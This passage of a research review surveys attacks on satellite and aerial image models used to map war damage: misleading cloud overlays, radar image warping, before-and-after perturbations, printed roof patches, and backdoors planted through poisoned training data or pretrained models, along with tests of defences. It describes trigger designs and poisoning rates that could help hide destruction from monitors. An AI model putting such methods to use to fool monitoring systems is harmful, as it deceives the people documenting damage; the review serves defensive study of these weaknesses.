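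The effect also varied with the kind of image. FloodNet, a set of aerial photographs taken after flooding, is the closest of the seven datasets to damage mapping. On FloodNet, CloudWeb brought weather text into GeoRSCLIP's top five for 28% of images, compared with an average of 43%. With RemoteCLIP, the figure was 4%.

Han and colleagues then checked whether the misleading text affected the answers of six vision-language models, using only the 303 cases in which the attack on GeoRSCLIP had already succeeded. Qwen2.5-VL was the most affected, with 172 answers that newly referred to weather. That is 57% of the selected cases, but only about 25% of all 700 if no answers changed in the other cases.

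Another language model judged the answers. It was instructed to count a mention of cloud as an error unless the original answer or the original search results supported it. But the altered images did contain cloud, so some of these answers described the picture accurately. Answers that missed what was in the scene would matter more to a monitor. In one example, Qwen2.5-VL described numerous buildings in the original image but reported no visible buildings in the altered one.

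The artificial clouds may be noticeable. Of 30 people who looked at one altered image, 21 thought the cloud was artificial, as did 19 of the 37 AI models that gave a usable answer about the same image. A single image is weak evidence of how visible the attack is in general, but the result suggests that automated screening could miss what many people would notice.

### Radar images

Radar works through fog and cloud, but the models that interpret radar images can be misled. *A Comprehensive Study on the Robustness of Image Classification and Object Detection* (2023), a survey, describes an earlier attack that required no knowledge of the networks it targeted. A single perturbation misled many different radar-recognition networks on a large share of images.

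*SRAW-Attack* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested an attack on MSTAR, a set of radar images of ten types of vehicle published by DARPA, the US military's research agency. The attack bends each image, instead of adding a pattern to it, by moving nine control points and stretching the picture between them. It allows only small shifts around the vehicle and larger ones in the background. With white-box access to eight models that were 96% to almost 100% accurate on the original images, the attack succeeded on 79% of images on average. The best existing method tested reached 74%.

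Bending the background works because the models rely on it heavily, even though it should have little to do with the type of vehicle. High accuracy on the original images hid this weakness. The changes are noticeable, however, because radar images contain large areas with little detail, which makes alterations stand out more than in photographs. On a common measure of similarity, where 1 means identical, the altered images scored 0.57 against the originals.

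Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that producing the same distortion in the real world "remains challenging". They suggest that deceptive jamming, which sends false signals back to a radar, might eventually do it.

The MSTAR results are a poor guide to whether the radar damage maps of Ukraine could be fooled. MSTAR models recognise a vehicle from its appearance in one image, whereas the Ukrainian tool detects change across a long series of readings. To hide damage to a building, an attacker who could edit the data would have to make the readings from several satellite passes after the damage look like those from before it.

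### Before-and-after pairs

Change detection is closer to what damage mappers do. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Remote Sensing Semantic Change Detection* (Yu, Xu and Ghamisi, 2026) reports attacks on six models that compare two images of a place, mark what has changed, and label what was there before and after. The tests used four datasets, two of cities, one of cropland and one of dry land, with resolutions from 10 centimetres to 30 metres per pixel. The attacker had white-box access and could change each pixel value by at most two of 256 brightness levels.

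The main measure was an F1 score that counts a changed pixel as correct only if the model gets both the change and the type of land right. On the original images, the models averaged between 62% and 76%. When the attacker altered both images, these averages fell to between 8% and 11%.

The score fell by 60% to 73% when the attacker changed only the earlier image, and by 53% to 70% when the attacker changed only the later one. The labels for the untouched date also became less accurate, because the models combine information from both images. For damage mapping, the later image is the more realistic target, since monitors may have obtained their pre-war images long before anyone had a reason to tamper with them.

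Damage maps depend mainly on whether the model detects a change at all. An attack on the full before-and-after labels reduced the F1 score for change detection by 23% to 32%, while an attack aimed directly at change detection reduced it by 70% to 86%. A monitor that tested its model only with the first attack would badly overestimate how reliable its change map was.

Perturbations designed on one model worked considerably less well on the others. This is more reassuring than the UAE-RS results, but Yu and colleagues applied ordinary white-box perturbations to the other models without the early-layer technique that two of them, Xu and Ghamisi, had used to improve transfer in 2022. An attacker who used that technique might do better.

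Pairs of images also have to line up, or the model compares a building with the street next to it. *Optimizing Latent Representations for Robust Building Damage Assessment Onboard Earth Observation Satellites* (2026) treats misalignment as an ordinary technical problem and shifts the later image by up to 150 pixels during training, so that the model can cope with poorly aligned pairs. Someone who could falsify the location data attached to an image might cause a similar shift without changing any pixels. A person comparing the two images would easily notice a large shift, but might overlook one of a few pixels.

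### From land use to war damage

None of these experiments attacked a model that maps war damage or detects munitions, and there seems to be no published test of an attack on any building-damage model. The change-detection results are the closest available evidence. *Adversarial AI in Insurance* (2023) raises the possibility that a slightly altered satellite image could make an insurer's model underestimate the losses from a natural disaster.

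Damage models are probably at least as fragile as land-use models when the attacker has white-box access, because they use similar kinds of networks and their categories are harder to tell apart. The main public dataset for training them is xBD. It covers 22 natural disasters in 15 countries and has four grades of damage, according to *A simple, strong baseline for building damage detection on the xBD dataset* (2024). *Building Damage Detection using Satellite Images and Patch-Based Transformer Methods* (2026) notes that the visual differences between grades are subtle. When two categories look alike, the model's score for the right one is often only slightly higher, and a small perturbation can reverse the order. FogFool produced errors of this kind. On every network, it mostly turned images of chaparral, a type of dense scrub, into "forest". An attacker might therefore find it easier to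 lower a building's damage rating by one grade than to make the model classify a ruin as intact.

Labelled examples of war damage are scarce, which makes it harder to predict whether an attack will transfer from the attacker's stand-in model to the monitor's model. Attackers and monitors may both train on the same public labels, but a careful monitor will add local ones, which improved results in Mariupol. If the monitor keeps its local labels private, the attacker's stand-in will match the monitor's model less closely.

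Attackers also have more to change on a damage map. A land-use classifier assigns one label to each image, and the attacker can use every pixel to change it, while a damage map has a separate result for each building or square of ground. To hide the bombing of a neighbourhood, an attacker would have to change many results at once without creating conspicuous false damage nearby. Xu and Ghamisi found segmentation models generally harder to mislead than scene classifiers for a similar reason. Some damage-mapping methods, including the one Mueller's team used for Syria, also adjust each result using neighbouring squares and other dates, which may remove isolated errors.

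Overall accuracy would hardly reveal an attack, because damage is rare. *PANGAEA* (2024), a benchmark for satellite-image models, notes that most pixels in xBD contain no building. In Aleppo, an attack that hid every ruin would lower a classifier's accuracy by at most 2.8 percentage points.

Yu and colleagues propose a more useful measure for change detection:

suppression rate = real changes that the attack hides / real changes that the model found before the attack

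For a damage model, the equivalent measure would be the share of correctly detected ruins that an attack removes from the map. A realistic test would alter only the later image, keep the monitor's usual detection threshold and design the attack on a model trained with different labels. It would also need to count false alarms in undamaged areas, because an attack that hides ten ruins but adds a hundred false ones would probably make analysts look more closely.

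## Outdoor tests with printed patterns

Someone who wants to hide a vehicle from an aerial camera usually can't edit the image, but can print a pattern and fix it to the roof. *CBA* (2023), which describes an attack that puts the pattern in the background instead of on the target, says research on physical attacks against aerial detectors is somewhat scarce. The tests described here used cars, a Jeep and model vehicles, all photographed from much closer than any satellite orbits.

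### Two early tests with opposite results

Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, attacked a detector that finds cars in overhead images, with white-box access to it. They designed their patterns using photographs of the two test sites, a side street seen from 40 metres up a building and a car park seen from a drone at 60 metres. One design was a sheet of 1.19 by 0.84 metres for the roof of a car. The other was a set of three strips, each 3.2 metres long and 20 centimetres wide, for the ground around the car. They used software to optimise both designs over many simulated viewing conditions.

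The team then filmed three cars with the printed patterns. In one example from the car park, the detector gave two cars scores above 0.9 without patches. With patches on their roofs, the scores fell to 0.315 and 0.396. At a detection threshold of 0.5, the detector would have missed both patched cars.

Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, had no such success. The team, mostly from RAND, an American research organisation, hired a drone photographer to film a Jeep driving around a desert property in California, mostly from 400 feet (about 120 metres). They attached patches, the largest 4 feet (1.2 metres) square, to the Jeep or laid them along its route. Unlike the patches of Du and colleagues, these were meant to attract false detections to themselves and draw the detector away from real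 objects nearby.

In edited images, the larger patch cut one model's average precision from 0.71 to 0.02, while a random pattern of the same size had no effect. The model's average recall fell only from 0.77 to 0.73, so it still found most of the vehicles among the false alarms. Outdoors, the team found no frame in which a patch worked as intended. They had expected the attack to fail only above a certain height.

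Hartnett and colleagues suspect that the problem was a mismatch of scale. One patch was 160 pixels wide and made for satellite images with 30-centimetre pixels, where it would cover 48 metres of ground. The printed version was about 40 times smaller. In a digital test, shrinking a patch to 89.5% of its original size cancelled its effect. The printing was probably not at fault, since close-up phone photographs of the printed patches produced many false detections. Patches pasted digitally into the desert footage also worked.

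The experiment is therefore weak evidence about patterns designed for the size at which the camera will see them. Only one of the eight patches was designed to tolerate changes of scale, between half and double size, though it also failed. The models were also poorly suited to desert footage, and the team tried only one method of attack.

In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND report on what appears to be the same filming, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues describe a small effect at low altitude. From about 100 feet (30 metres), patches made two of the models mark the Jeep as two objects. The effect disappeared higher up, where the camera could no longer resolve the patterns. A vehicle marked as two objects is still detected, which may be why the other account reports no successes.

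### The best layout changed outdoors

Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, also test the roof patch and the ground strips, and add a layout with strips on only two sides of the car. Their two measures, introduced by Du and colleagues, are both based on the objectness score, which is the detector's confidence that a box contains any object.

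For digital tests, the measure is the average objectness reduction rate (AORR). Researchers run the detector on the same image with and without the patch, and calculate how much the score of each car falls:

AORR = average of (s − s′) / s over all detected cars

Here s is a car's score without the patch and s′ its score with the patch. A higher AORR means a stronger attack.

Outdoors, no two frames are exactly alike, because the light, the camera and the car all move. Researchers therefore compare averages over two separate sets of frames, using the objectness score ratio (OSR):

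OSR = average score in frames with the patch / average score in frames without it

A lower OSR means a stronger attack. An OSR of 0.25 means that the average score fell by 75%, which is not quite the same as an AORR of 75%. Suppose a patch lowers one car's score from 0.9 to 0.09 and another's from 0.6 to 0.54. The reductions are 90% and 10%, so the AORR is 50%. The OSR is 0.63 / 1.5 = 0.42, so the average score fell by 58%. This is more than 50% because the car with the higher original score counts for more in the OSR.

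In the digital tests, the strips on three sides had the highest AORR, 85.51%. The table also gives average precision, which was 56.2% without a patch, and results for random patterns in the same positions.

| Layout | AORR, designed pattern | AORR, random pattern | Average precision, designed pattern | Average precision, random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch on the roof | 72.6% | 29.1% | 6.0% | 20.0% |
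| Strips on three sides | 85.5% | 20.7% | 7.5% | 27.3% |
| Strips on two sides | 67.4% | 15.7% | 10.9% | 39.7% |

Outdoors, the roof patch did better. The outdoor figures in the 2026 paper are those of Du and colleagues, whom Woo and Lee cite for them, so the two papers provide one outdoor experiment between them. These are the OSR values for parked cars with a direct comparison, or from the car park:

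| Car and place | Roof patch | Strips on three sides |
|---|---|---|
| Grey car, side street, sun | 0.251 | 0.429 |
| White car, side street, sun | 0.285 | 0.748 |
| Grey car, car park, sun | 0.509 | – |
| White car, car park, sun | 0.746 | – |
| Blue car, car park, shade | 0.208 | – |

Woo and Lee suggest that the strips are sensitive to small positioning errors and to the angle of view because they work by changing the car's surroundings. A roof patch moves with the car and stays in view. This explanation is plausible, but the outdoor comparison rests on two cars parked in the sun. The location mattered as much as the layout. Roof patches cut the white car's average score by 71% in the side street but by only 25% in the car park. If that car had scored 0.9 without a patch, it would still have scored 0.67 with one in the car park, and the detector would have found it.

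The results also depend on the measure used. By average precision, the roof patch was already the best layout in the digital tests. Woo and Lee conclude that simulating rain, snow and fog during the design doesn't help, because it lowered the AORR of every layout. But it also lowered average precision further for every layout, which means a stronger attack. A monitor would care more about missed cars than about the fall in confidence that AORR measures, since a detector can lose confidence and still find the car.

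### How much of the effect comes from the pattern

Any sheet of paper on a car's roof hides part of the car. To measure the effect of the pattern itself, researchers need a control patch of the same size, in the same place, that was not optimised to mislead the model. The random patterns in Woo and Lee's digital tests serve as this control. Woo and Lee attribute the fall in average precision mainly to the optimised patterns, but a random pattern on the roof accounted for 36 of the 50 percentage points lost. With strips on two sides, a random pattern accounted for only 17 of 45.

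In Du and colleagues' digital tests for the car park, random patterns cut scores by 51%, compared with 88% for the designed patterns. They didn't print any random patterns, so nobody knows how much of the outdoor effect a plain sheet would have produced. The result for aircraft in *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection* (2020) is more favourable to the attacker, because patches of random noise had a much smaller effect than designed patches of similar size, although this test was entirely digital.

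Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, made the control part of the measure:

net success = success rate of the designed patch − success rate of the control

The researchers placed 2-metre patches on vehicles in a simulated city and tested 11 models on 2,534 images of three vehicles that they had not used to design the patches. As a control, they used an ordinary cargo marking of the same size. An attack succeeded if a model detected a vehicle without the patch but missed it with the patch.

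Against the four object detectors, the designed patches succeeded on only 3% to 7% of the vehicles. The control, a cargo marking, succeeded between about a third and more than nine tenths as often, and the difference between the two never exceeded 2.6 percentage points. For one detector, the designed patch succeeded 5.3% of the time and the cargo marking 4.9%, so reporting only the 5.3% would have greatly overstated the effect of the patch's design.

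Models that label every pixel were more vulnerable than detectors. Against SegFormer-B0, one such model, the designed patch succeeded 12.7% of the time and the control almost never did. The largest net success, about 60 percentage points, was against a model that had found only 27% of the vehicles before the attack. The low rates against detectors don't prove that detectors are safe, since only one of the four was a white-box target and a stronger attack might succeed more often.

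These rates are for patches designed to work on many vehicles from many positions. The team also designed separate patches for each of 24 images, with no limits on colour or detail. Such a patch made SegFormer-B0 lose 47% of the vehicle's pixels outside the area the patch covered. With a similarly unrestricted patch designed for all the vehicles at once, the model lost only 6.5%, and with the printable version 3%. A picture of a vehicle vanishing from a model's output may therefore come from a patch that barely works on other pictures.

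### Printable colours and a test on model vehicles

Printers can't reproduce every colour that software can choose on a screen. Earlier work usually handled this by penalising colours outside a standard list. Shrestha and colleagues instead printed a chart of 216 colours, scanned it and measured the printed colours, which were on average about 46% less vivid than the requested ones. They then designed one patch using the measured colours and another using an idealised set, keeping all 17 other recorded settings the same, and repeated each design three times.

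The real printer's colours made the attack clearly stronger on three of the six models that label pixels from a fixed list of classes, but weaker on a model that takes written descriptions of what to find and on two of the four detectors. Monitors therefore can't count on the limits of printing to protect them. The team used eleven more patches to rule out its first suspicion, that duller colours forced the software to use coarse shapes, which survive better at a distance. Three random sets of colours, matched to the printer's set in number, brightness and vividness, gave success rates from 3.5% to 13.6%, so the particular hues seem to matter.

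For the physical test, the team printed patches at a small scale and put them on two die-cast model vehicles, indoors and on a driveway. Scale models can stand in for real vehicles because the size of an object in a photograph depends on the ratio of its length to its distance:

length in pixels = focal length in pixels × real length / distance

A 1:20 scale model photographed from one twentieth of the distance fills the same number of pixels as the real vehicle. The team took 24 pairs of photographs, with and without the patch, from directly or almost directly above. Of these pairs, 21 corresponded to altitudes covered in the simulation. In all 21, the detector found the vehicle both with and without the patch.

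Zero successes in 21 attempts doesn't mean that the true success rate is zero. To find the highest rate compatible with the result, the team used the standard formula for a one-sided 95% limit:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/21) = 0.133

In the simulation, the rate for similar views was 0.121, which is below this limit. At that rate, 21 failures in a row would still happen about 7% of the time. The test therefore detected no transfer from the simulation to the physical models, but it can't rule transfer out. The formula also treats the photographs as independent, but they came from only seven camera positions. If photographs from the same position tend to succeed or fail together, the evidence is closer to seven independent attempts, which would raise the limit to about 0.35.

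The patch hid a vehicle once, in one of the closest photographs. The team left the three closest pairs out of the calculation because they corresponded to a lower altitude than the simulation covered. They estimate that measuring a rate as low as 0.121 would take on the order of 100 usable pairs. They also warn against citing the 0.133 limit for full-size vehicles outdoors, since a scale model doesn't reproduce real materials, sunlight, haze or the movement of an aircraft.

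### The resolution limit

A printed pattern can contain far more detail than a distant camera can record. Shrestha and colleagues express this as the number of texels, the small squares that make up the design, in the width of one image pixel:

texels per image pixel = Rg / s

Here R is the number of texels across the patch, g is the ground sample distance in metres and s is the width of the patch in metres. In their example, a 2-metre patch has 256 texels across, and each image pixel covers 0.056 metres:

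256 × 0.056 / 2 = 7.17

The sensor blends about seven texels in each direction, or roughly 51 in all, into a single pixel, so most of the fine texture never reaches the model. The team's software therefore blurred the pattern during design so that the attack couldn't depend on detail the camera would lose.

Printing more finely raises R but wouldn't help, because the number of pixels across the patch is s / g, which depends only on the patch's size and the image's resolution. The table applies both formulas to the resolutions of satellite images. The last column gives the patch width needed to fill as many pixels as in the original example.

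| Ground sample distance | Texels per image pixel | Pixels across a 2 m patch | Patch width needed for 35.7 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 cm (the drone example) | 7.17 | 35.7 | 2 m |
| 30 cm (sharp satellite images) | 38.4 | 6.7 | 10.7 m |
| 50 cm (damage maps of Syria) | 64 | 4 | 17.9 m |
| 3 m (fire detection in Sudan) | 384 | 0.67 | 107 m |

At 30 centimetres per pixel, the patch covers only about 44 pixels. At 3 metres per pixel, it fills less than half of one pixel and can only shift that pixel's colour slightly. Du and colleagues used even smaller patterns. At 30 centimetres per pixel, their roof sheet would be about four pixels by three, and their ground strips would be narrower than one pixel.

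Simulations suggest that the attack fails at resolutions much finer than a satellite's. In near-vertical views, the patch misled SegFormer-B0 69% of the time when the camera was 19 to 30 metres up, but only 3.6% of the time at 50 to 63 metres. Even at 63 metres, each pixel covered about 9 centimetres of ground, less than a third of the width of a 30-centimetre satellite pixel. The control hardly ever succeeded at any height, so the decline came from the pattern losing its effect.

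The formula gives the amount of detail that survives, but not whether an attack works. From farther away, the vehicle and the patch look smaller together, so the patch still covers the same share of the vehicle. Shrestha and colleagues designed their pattern for 5.6-centimetre pixels. A pattern of a few large blocks, designed for 30-centimetre pixels, might work better in satellite images. But the attacker would have far fewer colours and shapes to choose from, and a detector may have trouble with so few pixels even without an attack.

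### From drones to satellites

Du and colleagues describe their results as evidence of a threat to models that process satellite images. However, their cameras were 40 and 60 metres above the ground, and images taken from those heights differ from satellite images in more than resolution. Light reaching a satellite passes through the whole atmosphere, where haze weakens contrast and shifts colours. The team used software effects to imitate weather, but these are a rough substitute for the effects of the atmosphere.

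Satellites can also view a place at an angle. In the simulation by Shrestha and colleagues, the attack's success rate fell from 29% within 10 degrees of vertical to zero beyond 60 degrees. An attacker who tests a pattern with a drone can adjust it and try again the same afternoon, but to check the result from orbit, they would have to buy a new satellite image and wait for it.

Satellites are in one respect easier to fool than drones. A satellite may photograph a vehicle only once before it moves, so a patch would have to work for only that image. A drone filming the vehicle has many chances to find it. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues calculate that even a patch with a 99% success rate would let a detector identify the vehicle about once every 3.3 seconds of video, often enough for software to track it.

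The RAND team's rough estimate, based on patches that failed, was that a patch would have to be at least as large as a football field to mislead a model at long range. That rules out patches on moving vehicles but not at fixed sites. A large building still has room for a much bigger pattern than a car does. At 30 centimetres per pixel, a roof 20 metres wide spans about 67 pixels, nearly twice as many as the 2-metre patch in the drone example. Czaja and colleagues tested even larger squares, but only digitally.

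Results for vehicles therefore don't show whether a large pattern could mislead a model that monitors buildings. The pattern would have to fool a model that compares images from two dates, and a new pattern on a roof is itself a change. An army that can cover a whole roof could also use a plain tarpaulin instead. Hartnett and colleagues argue that a patch is a serious threat only if it works at least as well as simple camouflage, but neither they nor Du and colleagues made that comparison.

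### How easily software and people spot a patch

A bright, irregular pattern on a roof may attract the attention the attacker hoped to avoid. Adam Van Etten makes this objection in *The Promises and Perils of Adversarial Camouflage*, written for IQT, an American non-profit that invests in technology for intelligence agencies. He pasted ten published patches into satellite images and trained a detector to find the patches themselves. Its F1 score was 0.999 on a separate set of 1,029 images. A monitor could run such a detector alongside a vehicle detector to catch patches that fool the vehicle detector.

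This test was close to the easiest possible, because the detector had been trained on the same ten patches. Van Etten ran a harder one in *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery* (2022). He designed 24 new patches to hide cars, vans, trucks and buses in drone images, trained a patch detector on ten of them and tested it on all 24. Some patches were partly transparent, so the vehicle showed through.

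The vehicle detector's average F1 score fell from 0.55 without patches to 0.38 with them. The patch detector averaged 0.68, about 24% higher than the vehicle detector's score without patches, so the patches were easier to find than the unpatched vehicles. Larger and more opaque patches hid vehicles better but were also easier to spot.

The exceptions were two black-and-white patches, which the patch detector mostly missed, with F1 scores of 0.13 and 0.12. The vehicle detector's scores fell to 0.25 and 0.38. Van Etten thinks the patch detector missed them because they looked so different from the ten patches it was trained on. If he is right, a monitor would need to train the detector on a large and varied collection of patches, and an attacker could look for a design unlike those in the collection. Real patches would also be rare, so most of the patch detector's alarms might be false.

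Natural-looking patterns might also answer the objection. In *Developing Imperceptible Adversarial Patches to Camouflage Military Assets*, Wise and Plested (2022) searched for a patch that would hide large military equipment such as aircraft, while limiting how noticeable its colours could be. Shrestha and colleagues mention another team's patch that imitates rust to look like ordinary wear. They also suspect that patches without fine detail would be harder for some defences to locate, but they didn't test this. *ColorFD* (2026), a study of patches that are easy to make, still describes adversarial patches as often conspicuous.

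Making a patch look ordinary can remove most of its effect. When Shrestha and colleagues limited a 1.2-metre patch to coarse, printable shapes resembling a cargo marking, its success rate against SegFormer-B0 fell from 4.2% to 0.1%. A larger patch kept more of its effect under similar limits, but an analyst who opened the image would also see it more easily.

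## Tests that corrupt the training data

Unlike evasion, poisoning changes the model itself. Crude poisoning adds enough wrong labels to the training data to make the model less accurate overall, which a monitor would probably notice when testing it. Most research therefore concerns backdoors, which are much harder to notice.

### Why a backdoored model passes its tests

In the classic method, called BadNets, the attacker adds a small pattern, such as a white square, to some of the training images and gives those images the label that the model should later produce on command. Dräger, Xu and Ghamisi (2022), in *Backdoor Attacks for Remote Sensing Data with Wavelet Transform*, write the result as a training goal with two parts:

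minimise Rₛ + λR_b

Rₛ is the model's error rate on clean images. R_b is the share of images with the trigger that the model doesn't give the attacker's label, and λ sets the balance between the two. The developer is only trying to minimize errors on the training set, but that set includes poisoned images, so training reduces both Rₛ and R_b.

The simple classifier that gave a ruined house a score of +2 can learn both rules. Suppose poisoned training lowers its weights by 0.1 on the white squares of a 10-by-10-pixel checkerboard in one corner and raises them by 0.1 on the black squares. In most photographs, neighbouring pixels are about equally bright, so these changes nearly cancel. When the checkerboard is present, its 50 white pixels lower the score by about 50 × 0.1 = 5, so the ruined house scores about −3 and is classified as "not destroyed".

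An ordinary accuracy test measures only Rₛ. The result is even more misleading if the developer tests on a held-out part of a poisoned dataset, because the poisoned images carry the attacker's labels and the test counts the model's wrong answers as correct. Tests for evasion can miss a backdoor too. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026), standard attacks on backdoored models caused many errors but didn't favour the backdoor's target class. The trigger patterns had almost no effect on unpoisoned models, so their effect depended on the poisoned training.

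### Experiments on land-use images

In the doctoral dissertation *Deep Learning from Space*, Brewer (2022) describes work with Jason Lin and Dan Runfola that later researchers credit as the first on backdoors in satellite image models. The team poisoned a land-use classifier trained on the UCM aerial images, and a model that rates road quality. The trigger, a white square of 25 by 25 pixels in the corner of the image, had a high success rate. At UCM's resolution of 30 centimetres per pixel, the square would be 7.5 metres wide on the ground.

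Dräger and colleagues wanted a trigger that people would be less likely to notice. They used a wavelet transform, which separates an image's broad areas of light and colour from its fine detail. They replaced 40% of the broad component with that of a trigger image and left the detail unchanged. One trigger image was a blend of ten scenes, and another was made of strips cut from ten scenes. The strips left faint horizontal bands in the poisoned pictures, while the blend only slightly changed their overall look.

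Islam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Sub-Band Backdoor Attack in Remote Sensing Imagery*, exploited the fact that many satellites record more than red, green and blue light. Their main dataset, EuroSAT, has about 27,000 images from the European satellite Sentinel-2 in 13 bands, each covering a different range of wavelengths. The team labelled every poisoned image "river" and put a bright square, 2 to 10 pixels wide, in its corner. The square appeared either in all 13 bands or only in the six most important to how the model recognised rivers.

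| Trigger and dataset | Images poisoned | Success rate | Accuracy on clean images, unpoisoned model | Accuracy on clean images, poisoned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White square, UCM | 30% | 45–86% | 90–98% | 82–86% |
| White square, AID | 30% | 94–100% | 89–95% | 88–95% |
| Wavelet blend, UCM | 30% | 67–85% | 90–98% | 84–94% |
| Wavelet blend, AID | 30% | 93–96% | 89–95% | 86–95% |
| Wavelet strips, UCM | 30% | 88–92% | 90–98% | 88–96% |
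| Wavelet strips, AID | 30% | 97–98% | 89–95% | 88–95% |
| Square in all bands, EuroSAT | 10% | 100% | 93% | 91–93% |
| Square in six bands, EuroSAT | 10% | 99–100% | 93% | 92–93% |

The first six rows come from Dräger and colleagues, who retested Brewer's square on four networks alongside their own triggers. The last two rows cover one network and nine sizes of square. The success rates measure different things, because Islam and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the model labelled the image "river", while Dräger and colleagues counted any wrong label. The wavelet triggers Dräger and colleagues used also replace so much of the image that an unpoisoned model might make some of the same errors, and they don't report how often.

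Dräger and colleagues designed the trigger to move each image to the next category on the list, so the model had to learn a different wrong answer for every category. With 1,050 training images, UCM had only about 15 poisoned examples per category, compared with about 50 in AID. This may be why the white square did so much worse on UCM. It is easier to train a backdoor that always produces the same answer, and someone hiding destruction would want a single answer such as "undamaged".

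Poisoning more images generally raises the attack's success rate but lowers the model's performance on clean images. With a faint wavelet trigger on UCM, clean accuracy fell from about 92% when 10% of the images were poisoned to about 63% at 40%. The white square lowered one segmentation network's average F1 score on clean images from 83% to 55%, a drop that any competent test would expose. The wavelet blend lowered the four segmentation networks' scores by 1 to 7 points, yet made them mislabel 85% to 90% of the pixels in images with the trigger.

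Both teams edited image files instead of testing real objects. A trigger that appears in six chosen bands but not in the other seven would be very hard to paint on a roof, and even the smallest EuroSAT square would be about 20 metres wide on the ground.

### Triggers that could exist on the ground

A party to a war might poison a model using only physical objects. It could lay a distinctive tarpaulin on empty ground that developers are likely to photograph for training, and the images would be correctly labeled "no building". If the model learned to link the tarpaulin with empty ground, the party could later use the same tarpaulin to hide a building from it.

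Lanier, Dhakal and colleagues (2023), in *Eroding Trust In Aerial Imagery*, simulated this attack on a classifier that decides whether a satellite image of Shanghai contains a building. They pasted patches only into training images without buildings and left all the labels correct. For the test, they used software to find buildings and put the patches on top of them. They tried two kinds of patch and poisoned 1%, 10%, 15% or 30% of the training images.

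The attack barely worked. The unpoisoned model was 93% accurate, and in seven of the eight combinations the poisoned model kept between 96% and 101% of that accuracy on images with the patch. In the eighth, it kept 89%, or an accuracy of about 83%. That result may have been chance, because it came with the lowest poisoning rate and the same kind of patch had almost no effect at a poisoning rate of 10%. Part of the loss could also have come from the patches themselves, which were designed to mislead a similar model without any poisoning.

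Lanier and colleagues offer three possible reasons for the failure. First, backdoors may only work in extremely accurate models. Later results from Islam and colleagues count against this, since their digital trigger succeeded every time on So2Sat, a dataset on which the unpoisoned model was only 62% accurate. Second, the patches varied from image to image, and even small variations seemed to stop the model from learning the link. If so, a real tarpaulin would have the same problem, because light and viewing angle change with every satellite pass. Third, the model could already recognize that those images had no buildings, so learning what the patch meant would have done little to improve its predictions.

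The last explanation points to a general difficulty for an attacker who can't change labels. The model can learn a correctly labeled image without using the trigger, whereas a wrong label forces it to rely on the trigger because nothing else in the image explains the label.

### Newer attacks and pretrained models

Attackers who control the image files can avoid that difficulty. *CBV* (Guo, Qin and colleagues, 2026) used an image generator to alter training pictures so that they looked natural and kept their correct descriptions, but contained traces of features from an image with the trigger. Four vision-language models trained on such pictures gave the attacker's answer more than 80% of the time when the trigger appeared. Checking labels therefore can't rule out a backdoor, although the test used everyday photographs and isn't evidence about satellite images.

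Researchers have also moved from classifiers to detectors, which find objects in images. In *OOBA*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) poison detectors used on aerial and satellite images. They shift the boxes around objects in the training data, change the objects' classes, or do both. The shifted boxes take in more of the background, which helps the backdoor work on tiny objects. Other attacks on detectors make objects disappear from the output, according to the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025). But *Backdoor Attacks on Prompt-Driven Video Segmentation Foundation Models* (2025) reports that older methods such as BadNets succeeded less than 5% of the time on models like SAM2, which outlines objects in video.

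The larger change since the first satellite experiments is in how developers build models. *The Emerging Paradigm of Geospatial Foundation Models* (2025) describes how large companies train general models on huge collections of satellite images and specialists then adapt them to particular tasks. This adaptation, called fine-tuning, takes far less data and computing than training a model from scratch. But a monitor that keeps its own training data clean can still inherit a backdoor from the company or website that supplied the general model.

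Testing a base model before use may not reveal a backdoor. An attack called BadBone, described in Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model*, plants a backdoor that stays inactive until someone adapts the model. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) describes a similar attack on image encoders, the part of a model that turns a picture into numbers, in which fine-tuning activates the backdoor. A supplier could inspect such a model, find nothing wrong and pass it on in good faith. These attacks target general-purpose image models, but Earth-observation models are also pretrained and then fine-tuned, so they are likely to share the weakness.

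### What the detection methods caught

Many defences look for a backdoor in the finished model. For each category, Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest pattern that would make the model assign all other images to that category. If one category needs a much smaller pattern than the rest, the model probably has a backdoor to it. Activation Clustering instead examines how the network responds to the training images in each category. Poisoned images may form a separate group, because the network recognises them by the trigger and the others by their content.

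Brewer's team found both methods unreliable on satellite images and proposed an improved version of Activation Clustering. Islam and colleagues then tested eight defences. When the trigger was in all 13 bands, Neural Cleanse detected it at five of nine sizes in one network but at none in another. Activation Clustering and three other methods together succeeded in only six of 36 tests. The team tested the other three defences on triggers in all the bands and in selected ones.

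| Defence | How it works | All bands | Seven less important bands | Six important bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-pruning | Removes the parts of the network that contribute least to its task, then retrains it | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| GangSweep | Trains a second network to reconstruct the trigger | 2 of 9 | 1 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| STRIP | Distorts each incoming image and checks whether the answer stays suspiciously constant | 6 of 9 | 5 of 9 | 3 of 9 |

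Islam and colleagues conclude that no method could defend against triggers in selected bands, but STRIP caught three of the nine triggers in the important bands. STRIP can reveal a backdoor only if someone has an image containing the trigger, so a monitor can't use it to clear a model in advance. It might still raise an alarm when an attacker uses the trigger.

Removing a backdoor is also difficult. The team gave Neural Cleanse the attacker's target category, then retrained the model on correctly labeled images containing the reconstructed trigger. For triggers in the important bands, the attack still succeeded at least 95% of the time for six of the nine sizes, though the rate fell to 14% for the smallest. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* adds that a model can remain vulnerable to other triggers after a defender has neutralized the known one.

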